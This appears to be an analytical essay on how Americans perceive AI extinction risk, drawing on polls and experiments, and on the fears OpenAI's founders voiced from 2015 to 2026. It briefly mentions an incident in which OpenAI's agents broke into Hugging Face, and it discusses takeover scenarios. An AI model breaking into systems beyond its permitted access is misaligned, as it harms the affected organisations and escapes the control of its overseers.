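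Every concern was positively correlated with every other. People who were especially worried about superintelligence also tended to be more worried about deepfakes, plagiarism and romantic relationships with chatbots. Neither explanation fits this pattern well. If people worried about AI mainly because its goals might be wrong, worry about superintelligence should have little to do with worry about students who cheat. If they worried mainly about AI's owners, concerns about authoritarian control, power concentration and inequality should go together, without much connection to concern about low-quality AI content.

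The general factor might reflect an anxious temperament or a dislike of AI as a whole. It might also come partly from how people answer questionnaires, because some choose "extremely concerned" more readily than others on any topic. Asking the same people about crime, pandemics and asteroids would help distinguish these explanations. If those ratings correlated with the AI ratings as closely as the AI ratings correlate with each other, the factor would have little to do with AI.

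About half of the variance remains unexplained, so specific reasons could still matter. Two people can be equally worried about AI overall and disagree completely about superintelligence. But a correlation between distrust of AI companies and fear of extinction would by itself be weak evidence that the distrust causes the fear, since almost any two worries about AI are correlated. It would be much more persuasive if it were clearly stronger than 0.48, the average correlation between pairs of concerns.

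Political views did not predict overall concern in this study. Conservatives were slightly less worried than progressives about inequality and discrimination, but not noticeably less worried about superintelligence. These results may be compatible with YouGov's finding about liberals and conservatives, although they appear to contradict it. A gap of 61% to 44% between two groups of equal size is a correlation of only about 0.17, which a study of 403 people could easily underestimate. The gap may also have widened after October 2025.

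### How seriously people take their own answers

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The magazine polled 3,008 voters between 29 May and 3 June. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought AI could end humanity but did not name it as a top-two issue.

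About 2% of all voters both thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and made AI a priority. About 7% of the voters who thought extinction was likely made AI a priority (2 of 27 percentage points), compared with about 5% of all other voters (4 of 73). These figures are very approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter considered AI a leading issue. About two-thirds of the voters who made AI a priority did not think extinction was likely, so they presumably cared more about something else, such as jobs.

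It would be strange to believe firmly that everyone was likely to die and still rank the cost of groceries as a bigger concern. Many people who call extinction likely may therefore be expressing vague unease or agreeing with something they have heard. If so, asking why they expect it won't reveal much, because they may never have considered whether a machine or a dictator would be responsible.

People who sincerely fear extinction might also not make AI a priority because they think extinction is a long way off, or that their vote can't prevent it. In the AP-NORC poll, few people thought that either major party was better at handling AI. The Minnesota truck driver who worried about his job also brought up *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", and said there was nothing he could do to control AI. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks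 the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls did not show how badly overturning *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

The share of Americans who seem to fear extinction also varies widely between polls. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. The same week, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of this.

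| Source and date | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May to June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov, February to March 2026 | They are concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

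Some of the increase between June and September may be real, because warnings about rogue AI were widely reported by September. But the difference in wording probably explains a lot of it. It is much easier to say you are "somewhat concerned" that something "could" happen than to say that it is likely. A person who gives extinction a 5% chance could truthfully answer yes to Quinnipiac and no to The Argument.

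Polls differ on which age group is most worried. The *AI Safety Majority Report*, by the advocacy group AIPI, found that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. Clearer Thinking found that age did not predict concern. These studies used different questions and samples, so "concern about AI" may have meant something different in each.

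### What people want done about it

Most Americans wanted AI development to be slower and safer. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted US companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety. Eighty-six percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that delayed progress. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% considered safety more important than staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% disagreed. CBS News found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

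We can infer little about which danger people have in mind from their support for these policies or for a complete halt. Safety standards could guard against both rogue systems and terrorists, and a slower pace would also give workers more time to adapt.

Questions about who should be in charge are more informative. AIPI found that voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans who should determine the development of superhuman AI. Their top choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. AIPI and the Institute both campaign for stricter rules on AI, so their choice of questions deserves some caution, but the results fit the widespread distrust that Quinnipiac found.

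People who want the government to restrain companies don't necessarily want it to own AI. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 47% of Americans trusted technology companies at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, compared with 37% for the US government and 22% for politicians. Moving AI from companies to the government might therefore make many people more worried. To find out whether a trusted owner would reassure people, a pollster should first ask each person whom they trust.

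Many Americans also distrust AI itself. YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 citizens that ended on 2 April, found that 64% had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions. Fifty-eight percent thought AI was worse than professionals at complex ethical decisions, and 56% thought it still would be in ten years. This distrust is closer to a concern about misalignment than about AI's owners, though people may simply think that AI is unreliable, without expecting it to pursue goals of its own.

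In March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools. Forty-four percent said they should, and 25% said the military should be able to use AI however it wants. Americans may distrust AI companies, but some may be less afraid of any particular owner than of AI controlled by someone nobody else can overrule.

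## Experiments that change what people read or are asked

Liberals are more afraid than conservatives that AI will end humanity, but the two groups also vote for different people, read different things and trust the government to different degrees. A poll can't easily separate the effects of these differences. In an experiment, the researcher decides at random who reads what. If 1,000 people read an article about a company building an army of robots and another 1,000 don't, the two groups will contain roughly equal numbers of liberals, anxious people and science fiction fans. If the readers are then clearly more worried, the article is almost certainly the reason.

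These experiments show what can change how worried people are, which may differ from what first made them worry. Someone whose fear of AI came from a film might become even more afraid after reading about dictators, and the effect might wear off by the next day. Even so, varying what people are told about an AI's owner or goals would give much better evidence than a correlation.

### Headlines about extinction

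Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three online studies between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, a third read about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

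Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed some of these ratings. Figures in bold remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without a correction they could expect three or four false positives (69 × 0.05).

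| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read about extinction became somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause it, but their concern about present harms did not consistently fall. The only sign of distraction was a drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction and did not recur in June. Neither worry therefore seems to displace the other, at least in the minutes after someone reads a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) does not rule out that extinction talk could still affect what governments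 and funders pay attention to.

University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarises the study as showing that "we fear for our jobs more than we fear for our survival". This slightly overstates the result, because participants thought existential harm was less likely than present harms but rated the impact of the two about equally. Few people probably believe that human extinction is no worse than misinformation, so the impact scale may not have measured what Hoes and Gilardi intended.

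The study also doesn't show which worry drives the other. If people fear extinction because they have seen companies use AI badly, then raising their worry about present harms should also raise their worry about extinction. The group that read about present harms could help test this, but Hoes and Gilardi focused on the reverse effect. Their headlines about bias and misinformation would be an imperfect test, since someone can blame bias on poor engineering without distrusting the system's owner.

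### Arguments about people and arguments about machines

Unlike Hoes and Gilardi, Katja Grace and Nathan Young compared different causes of extinction, in an earlier and more casual test. Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey of researchers, described it in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024). She and Young polled about 570 Americans in four rounds. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again.

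The arguments that raised estimates most were about "normal human processes getting out of hand". One reader observed that the top two both relied on humans misusing AI. Arguments about dangerous new agents came next, including a version of the misaligned goals argument, which AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out in a few lines.

This result favours the control explanation, but only weakly. In the main round of 500 people, 65% did not change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. With eleven arguments, only about 45 people can have read each one, so the order could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, as the third most compelling of the eleven arguments that AI might threaten humanity.

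An argument from expert opinion did worst. A reader suggested a good reason: the argument implied that experts put the risk at about 5%, while participants had started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. People who took the experts seriously would often have lowered their estimates. An argument meant to make people worry can therefore reassure those who are already more worried than the experts it cites.

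### Messages that might make people act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans messages on six themes, three per theme. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the 18 messages at random and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from calling everything important.

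Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

These people may still have believed in the danger. Someone can consider extinction quite likely and still feel that a petition about their children's safety is more worth signing. The scores are also relative, so a theme can come last even if everyone finds it fairly persuasive. Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one can lower the average a lot. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of one message about a chatbot therapist. Without it, the theme's average would have been zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often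 as they picked them as worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that either mechanism applies to AI. Neither mechanism has much to do with whether people blame a machine or its owner, so a message about a permanent dictatorship might do just as badly as one about rogue AI. The poor result for inequality weakly suggests that abstract complaints about who benefits from AI don't mobilise people either.

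A real event may make catastrophe seem less abstract. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 that reacted to scripts about AI. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and participants found catastrophic risks much more plausible. Most had not heard of the incident.

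Everyone in August heard the new script, so this was not a randomised experiment, and Engagious had also changed the script in other ways. More importantly, the script described three future dangers together: people causing a catastrophe with AI, people using AI to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself. The break-in is an obvious example of the third, but Engagious does not report whether it made that danger seem more plausible than the other two.

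### Naming a cause of extinction

Polls can also influence the worries they measure, as two YouGov polls from April 2023, now mainly of historical interest, show. In the first, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six percent were very (19%) or somewhat (27%) concerned. But the previous question, about the pause letter, had quoted its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have alarmed people.

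After criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens. It moved the question about a pause to later in the survey and dropped one about AI overtaking human intelligence. It first asked about the end of humanity in general, and then about AI alongside eight other possible causes. People could also answer that it was impossible for AI to end the human race, and 10% did. In total, 46% were again concerned.

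This makes it less likely that the alarming question produced the first result. The order of questions may still have an effect, because YouGov changed several things at once and their effects may have cancelled out. For example, removing a frightening sentence could have lowered concern, while asking people to think about when humanity might end could have raised it.

Naming a cause did seem to matter. Before the second poll mentioned any cause, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it, and 53% that a pandemic would. As in the AI Impacts survey, a specific danger got a higher figure than a broader one that includes it. YouGov calls this the conjunction fallacy. The difference was only three points for AI, which could be sampling error, but 23 for nuclear weapons. Some people may also have been thinking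 about how terrible a nuclear war would be, whether or not anyone survived.

So a poll that names only one explanation will tend to find support for it. A fair comparison would name both causes or neither.

YouGov's second poll also randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it mentioned the technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it added their critics' reply. With about 330 people per version, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

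Changing the options in a survey question can have a much larger effect than adding arguments. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between banning local data centres and allowing them with no rules specific to AI, and 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was to allow data centres with safeguards, 38% chose the ban. Quinnipiac's finding that Americans were more concerned about humans using AI than about AI agents may depend just as heavily on the two options. The result could have been quite different if the first option had been "AI companies" instead of "humans".

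### Experiments that come close to changing the owner

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary either what people read about AI or who is in charge of the rules. None of those described here varies both the AI's owner and its goals and then includes a question about extinction.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used the most similar design. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. Whether governments or firms would write the rules made about a quarter as much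 difference.

This is weak evidence that people care more about what AI does than about who runs it. Writing the rules for AI is not the same as owning it, and "safety" could mean protection from misaligned machines or from reckless companies. The proposals were about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, so probably few participants were thinking mainly of extinction. Another of Lundgren and Tallberg's results is more relevant to distrust. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it, while trust in technology firms made no clear difference to support.

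*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which a total of 2,702 people read about an AI system described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Autonomy increased the perceived threat from AI more than sentience did. People's fear can therefore depend on what an AI system is like, as the misalignment explanation predicts, but an autonomous system might have good goals, so this fear isn't necessarily about misaligned goals. Describing the AI as autonomous had no effect on which policies people supported.

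In a British experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the AI user was always the government, and some participants read about the risks of delegating tasks to AI. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of them, depending on the risk, then wanted less AI in government. Public control is therefore not enough to reassure everyone. The experiment did not include a private company for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would have been even less comfortable with one.

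*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms affects how people see it. In one passage, recommendation systems were "smart engines" that strongly influence what people buy and watch. In the other version, companies used the systems to influence people. This drew attention to the owner, although the study was not designed to vary who owned the AI. The choice of language had little or no effect on whom participants held responsible for harm, or on whether they thought humans might lose control of AI.

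A separate group's views changed substantially after they read articles that explicitly warned of catastrophe, so the 815 participants were not simply impossible to persuade in one sitting. Their responses count slightly against the idea that people fear AI because the way others write about it makes them imagine it has a mind. The experiment is a weaker test of Blix and Glimmer's theory, which is about machines that talk.

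### Four stories about owners and goals

A better experiment would vary the owner and the goals separately. Each participant would read one of four stories, chosen at random, about an AI system that can do almost all work better than humans. The system would belong to either a company or a public body, and independent inspectors either would or would not have been able to verify that it will do what its owner intends. Participants would then rate, from 0 to 100, the risk that the system will lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power. The question would not mention a cause, to avoid favouring either explanation.

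Suppose these were the average ratings. All the figures are invented.

| Owner | Goals unverified | Goals verified | Difference made by verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Public body | 35 | 10 | 25 |
| **Difference made by public ownership** | **5** | **15** | |

Public ownership lowers the rating by 10 points on average, (5 + 15) ÷ 2, and verification lowers it by 20, (15 + 25) ÷ 2, so in this example goals matter twice as much as ownership. But ownership matters three times as much when the AI's goals are verified as safe (15 points) as when they are not (5 points). Participants might reason that a system with unknown goals could ignore its owner anyway, whereas an obedient system's behavior depends on who gives it orders. A researcher who tested ownership only with unverified AI would find a difference of 5 points and might wrongly conclude that people hardly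 care who owns AI.

Other patterns would support other explanations. These figures are also invented:

| What drives the worry | Company, unverified | Public, unverified | Company, verified | Public, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the goals | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the owner | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Bad incentives and bad goals, each necessary | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the last row, the strong form of the mixed position, ownership matters only when the goals are unverified, whereas in the first example it matters more once they are verified.

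Participants can still disagree in ways the averages don't show. If half of them cared only about goals and the other half only about owners, the four averages could be 40, 25, 25 and 10, the same as in a group where everyone had both fears equally. The researcher could tell these groups apart by having each person read a second and third story, changing one detail at a time, and checking whose ratings change.

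The stories would also need careful wording, because readers fill in missing details. They may assume, for example, that a public body works more slowly or has no rivals. Survey researchers use the term "information equivalence" for keeping readers' other assumptions the same in every version. To achieve this, each story could state that the owner faces the same rivals and works at the same speed. The researcher should then check that participants believed this, and that they believed the inspectors.

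The researcher could also give some participants a story about the owner they trust most. To identify that owner, the researcher could use a question from *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a survey of 2,000 American adults, about which of several organisational forms people would trust to manage powerful AI. The options included the US government, a private company and a multinational partnership.

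The experiment would need a fairly large number of participants. If ratings typically varied by about 30 points around the average, 400 participants would give a margin of error of about 6 points for the overall effect of ownership and about 12 points for the change in that effect once the goals are verified. The 10-point change in the first example could therefore be due to chance. With 1,600 participants, the margins would shrink to about 3 and 6 points. Hoes and Gilardi recruited three times that many for their June study.

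## OpenAI from 2015 to 2026: what its founders said they feared

Unlike people who rate a danger from 0 to 100 in a survey, OpenAI's founders staked money and careers on the dangers they said they feared, so we can check their words against their decisions. Many of their private emails became public because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued it in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from the court exhibits and from OpenAI's own posts, mostly from 2015 to 2019.

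### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world.

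Altman did not explain why Google would be worse. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that the safest future was a "distributed" one in which AI empowered individuals. But he also proposed that a board of five (himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology entrepreneurs) decide how to use the technology whenever it wasn't obvious what was good for the world. He seems to have worried less about a small group having AI than about which group it was.

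Altman had no AI product to sell in 2015, so the claim that talk of extinction is marketing does not fit these emails well. But he was asking for help from a very rich man who already feared AI, which gave Altman a reason to sound afraid too.

In December Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the opening of OpenAI's launch statement. Musk wanted to ensure that "the power of digital intelligence is not overly concentrated". Altman's version said AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". Both are concerns about who controls AI, and neither draft mentioned AI that its makers could not control. However, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the statement was to attract talented researchers, so they may have left out anything that would put researchers off.

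Two months after the launch, Musk wrote that DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He said it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The "one mind" could be a machine or a person. He was clearer in April 2016, when a *New York Times* journalist wanted his reaction to Mark Zuckerberg. He said the founders had created OpenAI so that AI would be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person".

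Musk gave a different emphasis in court ten years later. Fortune (2026) reported that he traced OpenAI's founding to Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for putting humanity ahead of AI. If this is why Musk feared Google, his fear was partly about misalignment, because an owner who doesn't mind machines replacing people will do less to keep them under control. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he also compared advanced AI to a very clever child that nobody can control once it grows up, although its parents can give it good values. That is a concern about misalignment, but he raised it in a lawsuit where he benefited from looking like the defender of safety.

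### Whether a rival laboratory makes anyone safer

Founding OpenAI fits a concern about who controls AI better than a concern about misaligned goals. A person who thinks nobody can align AI has little reason to start another company that builds it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligence would kill everyone whether it came from a charity or from Google. But fear that Google will have AI to itself is an obvious reason to start a rival, because a strong second company would end the monopoly even if it didn't beat Google.

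The founders could reply that a careful builder reduces both dangers. This reply depends on Altman's assumption that somebody will build advanced AI anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Google would certainly build it without a competitor, with a 20% chance of a catastrophe from misaligned goals. A more careful laboratory has a 10% chance of causing one and an even chance of building advanced AI first. Founding the laboratory then lowers the danger to 15%. But if competition makes both hurry, and their chances of causing a catastrophe rise to 30% and 20%, the danger becomes 25%, which is higher than with Google alone. The reply fails if competition does more harm than the extra care does good.

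The founders were in a hurry. Musk wanted "a high sense of urgency" and expected DeepMind to "whip" them unless they hired the best people in the world. By July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the AI researcher who became OpenAI's chief scientist, thought building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) required the best results every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage".

In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in court papers warned Musk that giving away AI research might increase the danger, and sent him a post from Scott Alexander's blog. Sutskever accepted the main point. He wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" with a lot of computing power to build the unsafe kind. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, sharing the benefits of AI with everyone but not the science, and Musk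 answered "Yup".

The two concerns conflict in this exchange, because publishing the science spreads power but also increases the number of people who could build something dangerous. Sutskever and Musk preferred to keep dangerous science secret, so spreading power cannot have been their only aim. But secrecy also benefits a company with competitors, and Sutskever said that openness was useful in the meantime for recruitment.

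### The danger of an "AGI dictatorship"

By the summer of 2017 the founders believed they needed far more money than donors would give, and they began planning a for-profit company. They could not agree on who would run it. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to perhaps 16 people, and he would appoint four of them. Greg Brockman, another founder, understood that Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares. According to DW, Altman later testified that Musk had first asked for 90%.

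On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". One of OpenAI's goals was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and Musk himself feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would create one. They argued that it therefore made no sense to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to". They also told Altman that they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his "primary motivation".

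This is the clearest control concern in the emails. The dictatorship Sutskever and Brockman described requires an AGI that obeys its owner, as in Forethought's scenarios of human takeover, and they did not suggest that the AGI would disobey Musk. Their actions also fit their stated concern. They objected and risked losing Musk's money, even though they believed that working with him gave OpenAI its best chance of success. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

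They also had their own interests. In the same email, they admitted that they had not objected earlier because they were thinking about their shares. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces notes that Brockman made that November, including "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that converting the non-profit into a company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". A person can sincerely fear that someone else will become a dictator and also want that power, and the emails do not show which motive was stronger.

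In September 2017 Sutskever also expressed a fear of misaligned AI, suggesting on a call about the new company that its mission could be "to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" is short for existential risk, and "friendly" AI was a common name for AI with good goals. Which concern he mentioned may have depended on the topic of the conversation, since people can negotiate shares without discussing alignment.

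The choice of emails may have had a similar effect. Lawyers arguing over whether a company's founders betrayed one another have more use for messages about board seats than about how to align AI. OpenAI also chose which extra emails to publish. Private emails are better evidence of what people fear than press statements, but this collection probably exaggerates how much the founders talked about control.

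One of Brockman's emails from January 2018 fits the misalignment explanation better. He wanted OpenAI to put more effort into safety, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and said the company should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. Yet he also thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. If the other founders were as optimistic, that would help explain why they argued so much about ownership, since who owns an AI system matters most when the system does what its owner wants.

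Musk had told them the same day that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He came to think that OpenAI could compete only by joining Tesla, his car company, and that even then the odds were small. He left the board in February 2018. He still said he feared that Google would win, but his plan would have put OpenAI inside a company he ran. This is consistent if he feared other people controlling AGI and trusted himself to control it, but it is much harder to reconcile with his statement that no company or person should control AI.

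### The Charter and the capped-profit company

In April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. The draft said OpenAI would avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". It also said OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, cared about safety and was close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

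The promise to stop competing would reduce the pressure to rush but bring a monopoly closer, as would the merger of leading developers that Forethought generally opposes. The draft justified the promise by citing the danger of a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". On paper, then, the founders feared haste more than monopoly. But the promise covered only projects with the right values, so they still cared who the owner was. It was also easy to make, since it required nothing of OpenAI until a rival got close, and OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

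A draft announcement from March 2019 introduced the capped-profit company. OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars and had not been able to raise that much as a non-profit, but its leaders were afraid that becoming an ordinary for-profit company "would mean giving up our mission". The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and the non-profit would own anything above that. The non-profit's board would control the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

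The draft is also unusually explicit about the dangers. It names machines with wrongly specified goals (misalignment), malicious people who subvert AI systems (misuse), and an economy that grows out of control without improving human lives. The last is close to gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues described six years later.

The new rules mainly restrained owners. They did nothing directly to give AI the right goals, but they might have helped indirectly if the board was able to resist investors who wanted to skimp on safety. Altman told Musk in 2022 that the board could cancel all the shares if safety required it. But OpenAI needed protection from investors only because it had taken their money. In the 2019 draft, OpenAI planned to work only on new technology, not commercial products, but it released ChatGPT less than four years later.

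### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the board to do its job. The directors gave no examples. They mentioned OpenAI's mission of benefiting all humanity, but not extinction, misaligned AI or commercial pressure.

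The people involved have since described the decision in different ways. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. WilmerHale found that the decision resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

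Two months later, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, said that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes (Bloomberg, *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*). In 2026 she testified that his removal had no single cause. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote her as describing a pattern related to his honesty and "his resistance of board oversight".

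Sutskever, who was also on the board, had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he had collected evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). He also called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI" (Republic World, *OpenAI Showdown*).

Toner and WilmerHale do not necessarily contradict each other. The directors may have dismissed Altman because they thought he had misled them, including about safety processes. A board that cannot trust its chief executive's reports cannot easily find out whether he is using AI badly or whether his engineers are losing control of it, so the dismissal fits both concerns. It is weaker evidence of an urgent fear of misaligned AI, because the board put the chief technology officer in charge and announced no pause in OpenAI's work. All these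 accounts come from interested parties. Toner was defending a decision that had failed, and OpenAI had good reason to reassure its customers that its products were safe.

Altman returned within days. Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* reports that employees revolted and three of the old directors resigned. In 2017, Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because they expected the company to become more important than any individual. In 2023 the board had the legal right to dismiss anyone, but the staff turned out to have more power. Sutskever himself signed a letter asking for Altman's return, and later explained that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Someone who feared only unsafe AGI might have been willing to let the company collapse, unless he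 expected its staff to carry on elsewhere with even less oversight.

### The restructuring and Musk's suit

In 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI, the non-profit still controls the company and owns shares worth about $130 billion in January 2026. The founders had considered this type of company in 2017. Sutskever disliked the idea of an ordinary corporation because it would not be "beholden" to the mission, and Musk agreed.

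OpenAI says it moved away from a pure non-profit mainly because it needed so much money. That is a financial reason rather than a fear, although someone who thinks a careful builder must stay ahead could see the two as connected. The non-profit kept formal control in 2025, but the failed dismissal of Altman had left it unclear how much power that control gave it. It now held shares, like other investors, instead of a right to all profits above a cap on investors' returns. A growing fear of AI's owners would not obviously explain this change.

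Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the non-profit's mission, and Microsoft of helping them. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* that each side said it had wanted no one person to control AGI, and accused the other of trying to control it.

Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk told the jury the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. This is a version of the mixed position. He later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, was for-profit. William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, implied that Musk's fears grew sharper whenever somebody else was in charge, which in effect applies the test of changing the owner.

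The timing gives Savitt some support. OpenAI says that Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month that the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter he signed. Musk could reply, as Altman did in 2015, that others were going to build AGI anyway and it was better for someone careful to compete with them. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, was sceptical, pointing out that Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

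Altman testified that he and the other founders had not wanted AGI to be "under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. He described a "hair-raising moment" when somebody asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI after his death, and Musk suggested that control might pass to his children. His testimony matches the concern in the 2017 emails, which is a reason to take it seriously. But Altman had competed with Musk to be chief executive, and the same emails show that Sutskever and Brockman had not fully trusted Altman either.

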